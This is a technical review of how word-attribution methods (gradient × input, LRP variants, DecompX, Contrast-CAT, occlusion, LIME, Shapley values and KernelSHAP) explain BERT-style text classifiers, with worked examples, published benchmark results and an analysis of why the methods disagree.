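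IG has the same problem if its baseline sets the whole summed embedding to zero. Every point on the path is then a scaled copy of the input, and layer normalisation maps all these copies to the same output. The change in the logit therefore happens extremely close to zero, where ordinary step sizes miss it. A completeness check would detect this.

This cancellation may contribute to weak results for gradient × input on BERT, but that is a conjecture. The closest tests are experiments that removed the effect in other transformers.

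### Holding attention and normalisation constant

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the logit and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, so that the scores in each layer add up to the same total. In a linear layer, input i contributes xᵢwᵢⱼ to output j and receives a proportional share of that output's relevance:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Bach and colleagues designed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in 2015. LRP divides an output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and that output has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive 3 and −1. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used an early transformer version that propagated relevance only as far back as the attention heads, because its purpose was to find out which heads mattered.

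Attention is harder to handle in attribution than a linear layer because its output is a weighted sum, y = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, in which the weights pᵢ also depend on the tokens. Each token therefore affects the output through both its content and the weights. Ali and colleagues show that gradient × input counts both effects, and that the total attribution changes whenever the attention scores vary together with the token vectors. This is likely, since the model computes the scores from those vectors.

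Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation as constants during the backward pass. In the example above, holding the square root at 5 turns the function into x₁/5. Its gradient at (3, 4) is (0.2, 0), and the gradient's dot product with the input is 0.6, which equals the output. In code, this means calling *detach()* in each attention head and each normalisation layer, then computing gradient × input as usual. The change also reduces the time per SST-2 text from 0.017 to 0.012 seconds.

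On SST-2, holding only the attention weights constant raised the score in the word-restoring test from 0.847 to 0.855. Holding only the normalisation constant raised it to 0.907, and holding both constant raised it to 0.908. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from holding the normalisation constant, which fits the conjecture about BERT. However, these classifiers took only their embeddings and tokenizer from BERT and reached 81.3% accuracy on SST-2, while the fully pre-trained BERT of Han and colleagues reached 92.4%.

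Ali and colleagues also applied the method to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to look for gender bias in sentiment classification. They explained the difference between the positive and negative logits and compared the scores of names in film reviews. Neither male nor female names consistently scored higher, although the names that contributed most to a "positive" classification were common Western male ones, such as *lee* and *barry*.

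Treating attention weights as constants means that a word gets no relevance for its effect on those weights. Suppose *but* adds nothing directly to the vector at [CLS] and only causes [CLS] to attend more to *superb*. All the relevance then goes to *superb*, although deleting *but* would change the prediction.

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends relevance through the attention weights as well. It uses three main rules:

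1. **Products.** When an attention weight multiplies a value, each factor gets half of the product's relevance. If 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 has a relevance of 1.2, the weight and the value get 0.6 each.
2. **Softmax.** With inputs xᵢ, outputs sᵢ and output relevances Rᵢ, input i receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ). For inputs of 2 and 0, the outputs are 0.88 and 0.12. If only the first output has relevance, say 0.6, the first input gets about 0.14 and the second gets 0. A bias term absorbs the rest, on the grounds that softmax gives a positive output even when all its inputs are zero.
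3. **Normalisation.** The relevance passes through unchanged, which amounts to treating the divisor as a constant.

AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance at the softmax, whereas Ali and colleagues conserve it there by ignoring how the attention weights were computed. Achtibat and colleagues say that most earlier attempts to conserve relevance at the softmax could become numerically unstable.

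A comparison on IMDB with LLaMA 2, a model that generates text, scored each method by the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant tokens first and one for removing the most relevant first. AttnLRP scored 2.50, constant attention and normalisation 1.72, clipped gradient-scaled rollout 1.61 and IG 1.23. Gradient × input scored 0.12, barely above random, and plain rollout scored −0.64.

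The benefit of the extra rules depended on the model. Mixtral uses additional softmax functions to route tokens between sub-networks. In a question-answering test on Mixtral, the top-scored token lay inside the correct answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with constant weights. On Flan-T5, which has only standard attention, the figures were 94% and 91%. BERT has no such routing either, so the Flan-T5 result is probably the better guide to BERT, although neither experiment involved a BERT classifier.

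### Splitting the token vectors

DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2023, works forwards instead. At every layer it stores each token's vector as a sum of parts, one for each input token:

hᵢ = hᵢ←₁ + hᵢ←₂ + … + hᵢ←ₙ.

Each token's vector starts with only its own part. An attention step with fixed weights is linear, so DecompX can apply it to each part separately. Normalisation is also linear once its divisor is fixed. For the nonlinear functions in the feed-forward network, DecompX substitutes a straight line through the origin that gives the correct output at the current input. It also divides the bias vectors among the parts. Finally, the classification layer turns each part of the [CLS] vector into a contribution to the logit.

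Suppose the final [CLS] vector is (1.5, 1), the sum of (−0.5, 0.5) from *dull* and (2, 0.5) from *superb*. If the weights for the positive class are (1, −0.5), the two words contribute −0.75 and 1.75, which add up to the logit of 1. Rollout could not give *dull* a negative score, because it measures only how much each word is mixed in and ignores the direction of its vector.

If LRP also used fixed attention weights and the same linear approximations, it would give the same word scores as DecompX, apart from its treatment of biases, because both methods would describe the same linear network. DecompX has the advantage of scoring every class in one pass, but it must store n parts for each of n tokens.

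In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) compared DecompX with seven other methods, including IG, DeepLift, LIME and occlusion. They rescaled each erasure score so that the worst possible order of removing the words scored 0 and the best scored 1. DecompX scored highest on longer Yelp reviews, with 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. The large difference suggests that a method's success on one encoder is a poor guide to its quality on another.

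### Comparing activations with those of other texts

Another group of methods applies gradient × input to the vectors inside the network. CAT multiplies each token's vector after every layer by its gradient and adds up the results. AttCAT also weights each layer's result by the attention the token receives. Han and colleagues argue that these vectors contain much information irrelevant to the class. For the review *It is very slow*, AttCAT failed to highlight *slow* as a reason for "negative".

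Their method, Contrast-CAT, first subtracts the vector of a reference text:

sᵢ = Σℓ aᵢℓ · [∂f/∂hᵢℓ · (hᵢℓ − rᵢℓ)],

where hᵢℓ is token i's vector after layer ℓ, aᵢℓ is the average attention it receives, and rᵢℓ is the reference vector for that token. The references are training texts that score below 0.001 for the class being explained. For *It is very slow*, one of them was *It is a whole lot of fun*. This resembles IG with a real text as the baseline, except that it uses the gradient only at the input and not along a path.

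Contrast-CAT repeats the calculation with 30 references. For each resulting map, it removes the highest-scored tokens one by one and records the average drop in the class's probability. It then averages only the maps whose drop is at least one standard deviation above the mean.

Han and colleagues tested five models (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2) on Amazon and Yelp reviews, SST-2, IMDB and AG-News. The AOPC scores for BERT on the four sentiment datasets were as follows, with higher values better:

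| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| Rollout | 0.327 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.339 |
| Chefer and colleagues (with relevance scores) | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.432 | 0.458 |
| CAT | 0.482 | 0.440 | 0.452 | 0.632 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| TIS | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

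TIS uses clusters of activations to choose groups of tokens to mask. It took 22.7 seconds per SST-2 text, while Contrast-CAT took 2.1 seconds with its reference vectors computed in advance.

Contrast-CAT filters its candidate maps with a deletion test, which weakens this comparison because the evaluation is also a deletion test. Without this filter, its mean AOPC over the four datasets falls from 0.696 to 0.556, compared with 0.534 for TIS. Most of its lead therefore comes from choosing among maps with nearly the same test used to evaluate them, which any method that can produce several maps could also do. The choice of references still matters, since the score on SST-2 dropped to 0.089 when they came from the same class as the text. The comparison also omits IG, AttnLRP and DecompX, so it doesn't show whether Contrast-CAT beats the strongest alternatives.

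### Newer encoders

Methods that change the backward pass need code for each architecture. LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, supports BERT, and its documentation includes an example with a BERT classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatical. The documentation's list of supported models, which is described there as incomplete, does not include the later encoders DeBERTa and ModernBERT. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes a more general method that attaches LRP rules to the basic operations a deep-learning library records when it runs a model, so a new architecture should not need its own rules.

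DeBERTa is a particular problem because it represents each token's content and position as separate vectors and combines them inside attention. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) found that standard tools only partly supported this design, and they wrote their own versions of occlusion, gradient × input and gradient-scaled attention. They also rated CA-LIG's support for DeBERTa as limited. CA-LIG, a 2026 method by Mersha and Kalita, combines gradients from each layer with class-specific attention gradients.

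The cancellation described above changes when a model keeps position vectors separate. If the model normalises the word embedding without first adding a position embedding, there is no position score to offset the word's score, so the dot product at the word embedding vanishes. Developers who use gradient × input on such a model should therefore check the size of the scores before ranking words.

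*Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore the positional encoding, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance of a word's position in the text.

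## How do removing and replacing words yield scores?

Perturbation methods run the classifier on altered copies of a text and work out from the outputs how much each word contributed. Unlike gradient and attention methods, they don't need access to the inside of the network, so they also work on a hosted classifier that returns only probabilities. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) note in *Double Trouble* that at least 25 attribution methods use perturbation. These methods differ in which words they remove together and what they put in their place.

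### Occlusion: one word at a time

Occlusion removes each word in turn and records the change in the output:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i).

If removing *superbly* lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.92 to 0.35, the word scores 0.57. With two classes, the probability of "negative" rises by the same amount, so the word scores −0.57 for that class. A word's scores over all classes add up to zero, a property that Harbecke and Alt (2020) call class zero-sum in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. This property holds for probabilities but not for logits.

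Like the plain gradient, occlusion fails when several words provide the same evidence. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for *superb, wonderful film* as long as at least one of the two adjectives is present, and 0 otherwise. Removing any single word leaves the output at 1, so all three words score 0. Longer texts tend to contain more of this redundancy. LIME and Shapley values address the problem by removing several words at once, though they do so in different ways.

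### LIME: a linear model of the classifier

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of one text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the software did by default in October 2020:

1. List the d distinct words of the text.
2. Draw a number s between 1 and d at random, then pick s words at random and delete every copy of them. Record the result as a row of d ones and zeros, with 1 for each word that remains.
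3. Run the classifier on the remaining text and record the probability of the chosen class.
4. Give the copy a weight that depends on how much of the text remains.
5. Repeat until there are 5,000 copies.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the probabilities from the ones and zeros. The coefficient of each word is its score.

The weight in step 4 comes from a proximity kernel, a function that counts copies close to the original more heavily:

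π(s) = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)),

where ν is the kernel width. At the default of ν = 0.25, a copy that has lost one word in ten gets a weight of 0.98. A copy that has lost half its words gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine in ten gets 0.02. The regression then chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σₖ πₖ (yₖ − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢzₖᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ βᵢ²,

where yₖ is the probability for copy k, and zₖᵢ is 1 if word i remains in it. The last term discourages large coefficients, but with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words it has little effect. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a limited number of words and fit the regression to those alone.

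The kernel width matters more. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and in one of their examples the word *came* had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. With a narrow kernel, the scores describe how the classifier behaves when a few words are missing, while a wide kernel also includes texts missing most of their words.

### Shapley values: every order of arrival

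Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. For a text, the words are the members. Write v(S) for the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are present. The Shapley value of word i in a text of n words is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other words. The second bracket is the change in the output when word i joins S. The first is the share of all n! orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The value is therefore the average change that the word causes when the words arrive in random order. In the film example, *superb* raises the output from 0 to 1 if it arrives before *wonderful* and changes nothing if it arrives after, so it gets ½.

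| | *superb* | *wonderful* | *film* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME (default settings, many copies) | about 0.4 | about 0.4 | about 0.2 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 0 |

LIME gives *film* a positive score although the word never affects the output. A linear model can't express "either adjective is enough", and some of the resulting error goes into the score for *film*. The coefficients and the intercept of about 0.3 also add up to 1.3, while the classifier's output for the full text is 1. The short text exaggerates these errors, but they illustrate a general result from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP. Among methods that explain the output as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values always satisfy both completeness, with v(∅), the output when every word is missing, as the base value, and consistency.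 Consistency means that if a model changes so that a word's effect grows or stays the same in every context, the word's score must not fall.

It helps to check the base value before reading the scores. If a classifier gives an empty review a positive probability of 0.80 and the full review 0.92, all the word scores together account for only the 0.12 difference.

The exact formula needs the output for every subset of the words, which is 2ⁿ texts. Permutation sampling approximates it:

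1. Start with every word missing.
2. Put the words in a random order.
3. Restore them one by one in that order, and credit each word with the change in the output when it returns.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average each word's credits.

The credits within each order add up to f(x) − v(∅), so the total is exact even if one samples a single order, and only its division among the words is uncertain.

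### KernelSHAP: the same values from a regression

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces exact Shapley values if one drops the penalty and changes the weights. A copy that keeps s of the n words must have the weight

π(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. For ten words, a copy that keeps one word or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has 0.0014. Nearly empty texts therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME almost ignores them. The formula gives an infinite weight to the empty text and the full text, which forces the fitted model to match the classifier exactly on both.

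Fitting this regression to all 2ⁿ copies would be as slow as the exact formula, so KernelSHAP uses a sample. The package *shapr* (2025) always includes the empty and the full text and draws the others with probabilities proportional to their weights. Each copy helps estimate every word's score. In tests on decision trees, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found this regression much more accurate than averaging over random orders.

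### The partition explainer: words in groups

The SHAP software library can also remove phrases instead of scattered words. Its partition explainer, one of many SHAP variants for language (*SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, a 2022 review by Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, covers the field), first arranges the words in a tree that joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and phrases into larger units. Then it works downwards:

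1. Split the text into the two largest groups, A and B.
2. Run the classifier with both groups, with A alone, with B alone and with neither.
3. Credit A with the average of two changes: the effect of adding A to the empty text and the effect of adding A to B. Do the same for B.
4. Split each group in two and divide its credit in the same way, down to single tokens.

The tree affects the scores. Suppose a classifier recognises *not half bad* as praise only when all three words are present. Ordinary Shapley values give each word ⅓. If the tree joins *half* and *bad* first, *not* gets ½ and the other two get ¼ each, but if it joins *not* and *half* first, *bad* gets ½ instead. The method is faster than computing ordinary Shapley values because the number of texts the classifier must score grows with the square of the input's length instead of doubling with every word. If its budget runs out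 early, the explainer divides a group's remaining credit equally among its tokens.

### The number of runs and the error that remains

Take a 128-token input. [CLS] and [SEP] stay in place, which leaves 126 tokens to remove. If each token counts as a separate unit, the methods need the following numbers of classifier runs:

| Method | Texts to classify |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 127 |
| LIME with default settings | 5,000 |
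| Partition explainer, complete, with a balanced tree | about 10,700 |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders | 12,502 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2¹²⁶, or about 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

KernelSHAP has no fixed cost, because the user sets the number of copies.

For the sampling methods, more runs buy accuracy at a falling rate. In the film example, each random order credits *superb* with either 0 or 1, with equal chances, so a single order has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over m orders has a standard error of 0.5/√m:

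| Orders | Runs for the 128-token input | Standard error of such a word |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3,127 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 12,502 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 50,002 | 0.025 |

Halving the error takes four times as many orders. LIME follows the same rule. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that its scores settle around fixed values, and the number of copies their guarantee requires grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. That number also grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so the guarantee is far too conservative for choosing the number of copies in practice.

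Two runs of LIME or KernelSHAP on the same model and text can therefore disagree because they drew different masks. Suppose that two words have true scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.05. About one run in four will rank the words in the wrong order. With four times as many copies, about one run in thirteen will. LIME's selection step can also make runs differ, because a word near the cut-off may appear in one explanation and be missing from the next. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty.

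Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but not more accurate. Repeating the explanation with several seeds is more informative because it shows which differences between word scores are larger than the noise. Occlusion and the partition explainer use no random draws, so they give the same scores every time.

More samples can't correct for a poor choice of how to represent a missing word. As the sample grows, KernelSHAP's estimates approach the true Shapley values of v, according to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), but v itself depends on how the software represents a missing word. As Sarpong and Commey point out, KernelSHAP inherits the assumptions built into that choice.

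### What to put in the gap

BERT has no input that means "no word here". Each substitute asks the classifier a different question. For *dull* in *A dull plot, but superbly acted*, the options are:

| Replacement | What the classifier reads | Question behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A plot, but … | What if the text were a word shorter? |
| [MASK] | A [MASK] plot, but … | What if the placeholder from pre-training stood here? |
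| [UNK] | A [UNK] plot, but … | What if the tokenizer could not represent this word? |
| [PAD] | A [PAD] plot, but … | What if filler stood here? |
| Zero vector | A (position without a word) plot, but … | What if this position carried no word content? |
| Language model | A thin plot, A simple plot, … | What if the reviewer had chosen another likely word? |

Deletion moves every later token one place to the left, which also changes their position embeddings. Replacement keeps the length. [UNK] is rare in BERT's training because the tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into known pieces. [PAD] normally comes after the end of a text, where the attention mask excludes it. If the mask also excludes a [PAD] placed mid-sentence, the word is removed but leaves a gap in the position numbering. Otherwise, the other tokens attend to [PAD] as if it were a word.

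In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) call one of their comparison methods "zero erasure", but it inserts [PAD], which is token number 0 in BERT's vocabulary, rather than a vector of zeros.

All these substitutes can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change because the text is odd rather than because a word is missing. For *It's also, clearly, great fun*, Kim and colleagues report a positive probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with [PAD] lowers the probability to 0.890, which makes the comma look important, but replacing the comma with *a* lowers it only to 0.977. Harbecke and Alt describe a more systematic error, which would occur if a classifier labeled any ungrammatical text negative. Deleting *masterpiece* from *It's a masterpiece* leaves *It's a*, which would be labeled negative, but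 deleting almost any other word would have the same effect. Nearly every word in a positive review would therefore seem to matter, while no word in a negative review would.

### Replacements from a language model

Both teams propose the same remedy, which Kim and colleagues call input marginalisation. It scores a word as follows:

1. Replace the word with [MASK] and ask BERT, in its original role as a language model, how probable each vocabulary entry w is in that place.
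2. Put each candidate into the text and run the classifier on the result.
3. Average the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities: f̄ᵢ = Σ_w p(w | rest of text) · f(text with w).
4. Subtract this average from the original output.

In the last step, Kim and colleagues compare log odds, while Harbecke and Alt compare probabilities. Harbecke and Alt also draw 100 replacements at random instead of going through the vocabulary. Kim and colleagues found that keeping only the entries with a probability above 0.00001 gave almost identical scores. That still left an average of 791 candidates per token, which would need about 99,700 classifier runs for the 128-token input. Pham and colleagues reached the same conclusions with the ten most likely candidates, which would take about 1,260 runs.

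Replacing words with a language model's suggestions gives considerably different scores from deleting them. Harbecke and Alt explained RoBERTa classifiers and found that their replacement scores had a correlation of 0.52 with deletion scores on SST-2, and only 0.25 on a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. For example, deleting *forced* from the film review *forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending* leaves a plainly negative text, so the word gets a low score. But the language model sometimes suggests *warm* or *beautiful* instead, and either word switches the classifier to "positive", so *forced* gets a high score under replacement.

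The method has a blind spot of its own. Let p be the language model's probability for the original word, and let g be the average output over all the other candidates. The score, as a difference of probabilities, is then

f(x) − [p · f(x) + (1 − p) · g] = (1 − p)(f(x) − g),

which can never exceed 1 − p in size. In the phrase *a good stepping stone*, BERT gives *stepping* a probability of 0.979. The word can score at most about 0.02, even for a classifier that relies on it completely. Pham and colleagues randomised their classifier's weights three times, and the scores of such words stayed near zero. Word pieces are especially at risk, because one half of a split word often gives away the other.

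The scores also depend on the language model's training. When Kim and colleagues trained their language model further on film reviews, the score of *film* in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, presumably because the model had learned to expect the word there. Input marginalisation thus measures what a word adds to its context, so it can give a predictable word a low score even if the classifier depends on it.

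Kim and colleagues reported that their method, input marginalisation, beat replacement with [PAD] or [UNK], but their test itself replaced words with BERT's suggestions. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison and added plain deletion. Input marginalisation came first when the test used BERT's suggestions and last when the test deleted words. In tests that retrain the classifier, it was no better than deletion. These results show no clear benefit from the method's extra computation for single words.

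The case for fluent replacements is stronger when many words are missing, as in LIME, which deletes half the text from each copy on average. Pham and colleagues filled each gap with the word BERT rated most likely. This consistently improved LIME's results in the retraining tests, but not its agreement with human highlights.

In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) have a large language model write the altered texts. These can contain words that the original lacks, and the procedure ensures they cover all the classes. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *LIME-LLM* that a free paraphrase changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so a regression can't separate their effects on the output. In their method, the language model fills only the masked slots and must leave all other words unchanged. It writes 20 texts for each explanation, half meant to preserve the label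 and half to change it.

On SST-2, this method agreed with human highlights slightly better than integrated gradients did, with a ranking score of 0.681 against 0.665. The test used only 50 sentences per dataset and measured plausibility, not faithfulness. Standard LIME also scored suspiciously low, with 0.336 on hate speech and 0.255 on grammar, when a random ranking would get about 0.5. Noise from broken sentences should pull scores towards 0.5, not far below it, so the cause may be a reversed sign or a faulty setting. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, while the text version that Mardaoui and Garreau examined used 25 on the software's own scale (the 0.25 above).

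The design also lets the language model's learned associations influence the explanation. When the goal is to change the label, the procedure preferentially masks words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words. The regression may then give those words higher scores partly because the procedure chose them. With 20 texts for a sentence of 20 or more words, the regression also has more coefficients than data points, so many fits are equally good and the penalty determines which one is used.

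### Fitting these methods to BERT

TransSHAP, a program introduced in *BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues, 2021), connects KernelSHAP, which takes a table of numbers, to BERT, which takes tokens. It splits a tweet into words, punctuation marks and emojis and gives each a number. KernelSHAP alters this list of numbers, TransSHAP turns each altered list back into text, and BERT's tokenizer then cuts the words into pieces. Each score therefore belongs to a whole word, and no altered text contains *##ly*, the second piece of *superbly*, without *superb*. Tokenizers normally add [CLS] and [SEP] to each text, so both stay in place. With sentence pairs, the [SEP] between the two sentences must also stay, because the classifier needs it to separate them.

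TransSHAP draws its replacement words at random, and Kokalj and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce meaningless sentences. To evaluate the method, they surveyed 38 people about its display but did not test the scores. In the survey, 54% preferred LIME's display, 40% TransSHAP's and 6% SHAP's.

By default, LIME removes all copies of a word at once, which suits older classifiers that only count words. BERT can treat the *not* in *not dull* differently from the *not* in *not funny*, so a separate feature for each occurrence suits BERT better.

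### Explanations from a trained network

Some methods avoid the repeated runs by training a second network to produce the scores. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) report more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP on four text tasks, without altering the text once training is over. A network that agrees so closely with LIME and SHAP would also reproduce many of their mistakes.

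Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, train a network to output a mask value between 0 and 1 for each token, and multiply the token's embedding by that value. The training rewards masks that preserve the correct classification, hide as much as possible, produce an uncertain classification when inverted, and change little between neighbouring tokens. The last requirement produces continuous passages instead of scattered words. They tested the method on DNA sequences, not ordinary text. Explaining 103,638 sequences took 20 minutes, after nearly 16 hours of training, while LIME needed 26 seconds for each sequence and level of classification.

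With the masks applied, the classifier identified the broadest biological group with 98.4% accuracy, compared with 99.1% without them. When Berman and colleagues rounded the mask values to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 76.4%. The classifier was evidently still using tokens with low mask values, so a low value did not mean a token was irrelevant. In BERT, such a mask would have to act after the first layer normalisation, because that step cancels any positive scaling of a token's summed embedding.

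## Why do methods disagree about the same prediction?

Sampling noise and faulty software can make two methods disagree, but exact calculations can disagree too. Take the phrase *not bad* again, this time with a classifier that treats each word alone as negative. It gives an empty text a positive score of 0, *not* alone −1, *bad* alone −2, and the full phrase 1. If a is 1 when *not* is present and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for *bad*, the output is

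f(a, b) = −a − 2b + 4ab.

The first two terms are the effects of the words alone. The last is an interaction, worth 4 points when both words are present.

### Five methods, two answers

Occlusion removes one word at a time from the full phrase, whose output is 1, and scores the word by how much the output drops. Without *not*, the output is −2, so *not* scores 1 − (−2) = 3. Without *bad*, the output is −1, so *bad* scores 1 − (−1) = 2.

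Gradient × input treats a and b as continuous variables. The slopes are ∂f/∂a = −1 + 4b and ∂f/∂b = −2 + 4a. For the full phrase, a and b are both 1, so the slopes are 3 and 2. Multiplying each slope by its input of 1 gives attributions of 3 and 2.

IG averages these slopes along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where a and b both equal α. The slope for *not* is −1 + 4α, which rises from −1 to 3 and averages 1. The slope for *bad* is −2 + 4α, which rises from −2 to 2 and averages 0.

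A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over the two orders in which the words can be added. Adding *not* changes the output by −1 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so it scores 1. Adding *bad* changes the output by −2 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, so it scores 0.

LIME with equal weights fits a linear model to all four texts. Since each combination of words occurs once, a word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average without it. This gives (−1 + 1)/2 − (0 − 2)/2 = 1 for *not* and (−2 + 1)/2 − (0 − 1)/2 = 0 for *bad*, with an intercept of −1. Without an intercept, the coefficients would be ⅓ for *not* and −⅔ for *bad*, so a setting that few users notice can change *bad* from neutral to negative.

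| Method | *not* | *bad* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| IG from zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The occlusion scores (3, 2) measure how much the output would fall if each word were removed from the phrase. The Shapley values (1, 0) measure how much each word adds on average, across the cases where the other word is present and absent. The scores differ because occlusion credits the whole interaction of 4 to each word, while Shapley values give each word half. Both sets of scores are correct but easy to misread. A Shapley value of 0 for *bad* does not mean that the classifier ignores the word, and the occlusion scores add up to 5 although the output is only 1.

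The methods match because the function is simple. If a classifier's output curves between a word's embedding and its replacement, gradient × input and occlusion give different scores. With three words, LIME and Shapley values also differ. If only the full phrase *not half bad* scores 1 and everything else scores 0, each word has a Shapley value of ⅓ but a coefficient of ¼ in LIME with equally weighted samples.

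### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models at work. Of them, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared, and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

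Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the k highest-scored features in each explanation:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

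The other two compare a chosen set of features, which can be the whole text. One is Spearman's rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Suppose one method's top four words for the example review are *superbly* (+), *dull* (−), *but* (+) and *plot* (−), and another method's are *superbly* (+), *dull* (+), *plot* (−) and *acted* (+). Three words appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Rank agreement is 0.5, because only *superbly* and *dull* keep their positions. Sign agreement is also 0.5, because *dull* changes sign. Signed rank agreement is 0.25, because only *superbly* keeps both its position and its sign. On *not bad*, occlusion and Shapley values rank the words in the same order but differ on whether *bad* matters at all.

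For text, Krishna and colleagues explained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word, on AG-News. They compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but two random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02. The measure is also strict, because a word counts only if both methods give it the same rank. If one method puts a new word first and then repeats the other's list, ten of the 11 words match but rank agreement is 0. The highest feature agreement that they mention for text, between the plain gradient and gradient × input, was 0.61, compared with 0.25 by chance.

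In a separate study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for a model that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched intuition. Only 14 participants said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Two of them used a measure of faithfulness to resolve these disagreements, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, and five had no way of resolving them. The last two groups make up the paper's headline figure, that 86% (12 of 14) used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do.

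### Transformers disagree more

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2021) compared LIME, IG, DeepLift and two SHAP estimators on 500 texts from each of five datasets. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The mean τ was 0.428 for a bidirectional LSTM and 0.109 for DistilBERT, so on average two methods ordered about 71% of token pairs alike on the LSTM and 55% on DistilBERT. Random rankings would agree on 50%.

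The full results, which Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) published in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, suggest that different questions are not the only cause. These are the correlations on SST-2:

| Pair of methods | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and IG | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| IG and DeepLift | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| IG and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| DeepLift and Deep-SHAP | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |

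Grad-SHAP builds on IG and Deep-SHAP on DeepLift, but both are supposed to approximate Shapley values. Their correlation on DistilBERT is only 0.04, so at least one of them must be a poor approximation there. DeepLift is a likely cause because it has trouble with the products in attention. LIME's sampling noise probably also lowered the agreement figures, because Neely and colleagues used only 1,000 altered copies per text. But they used the same number for the LSTM, where agreement was much higher, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

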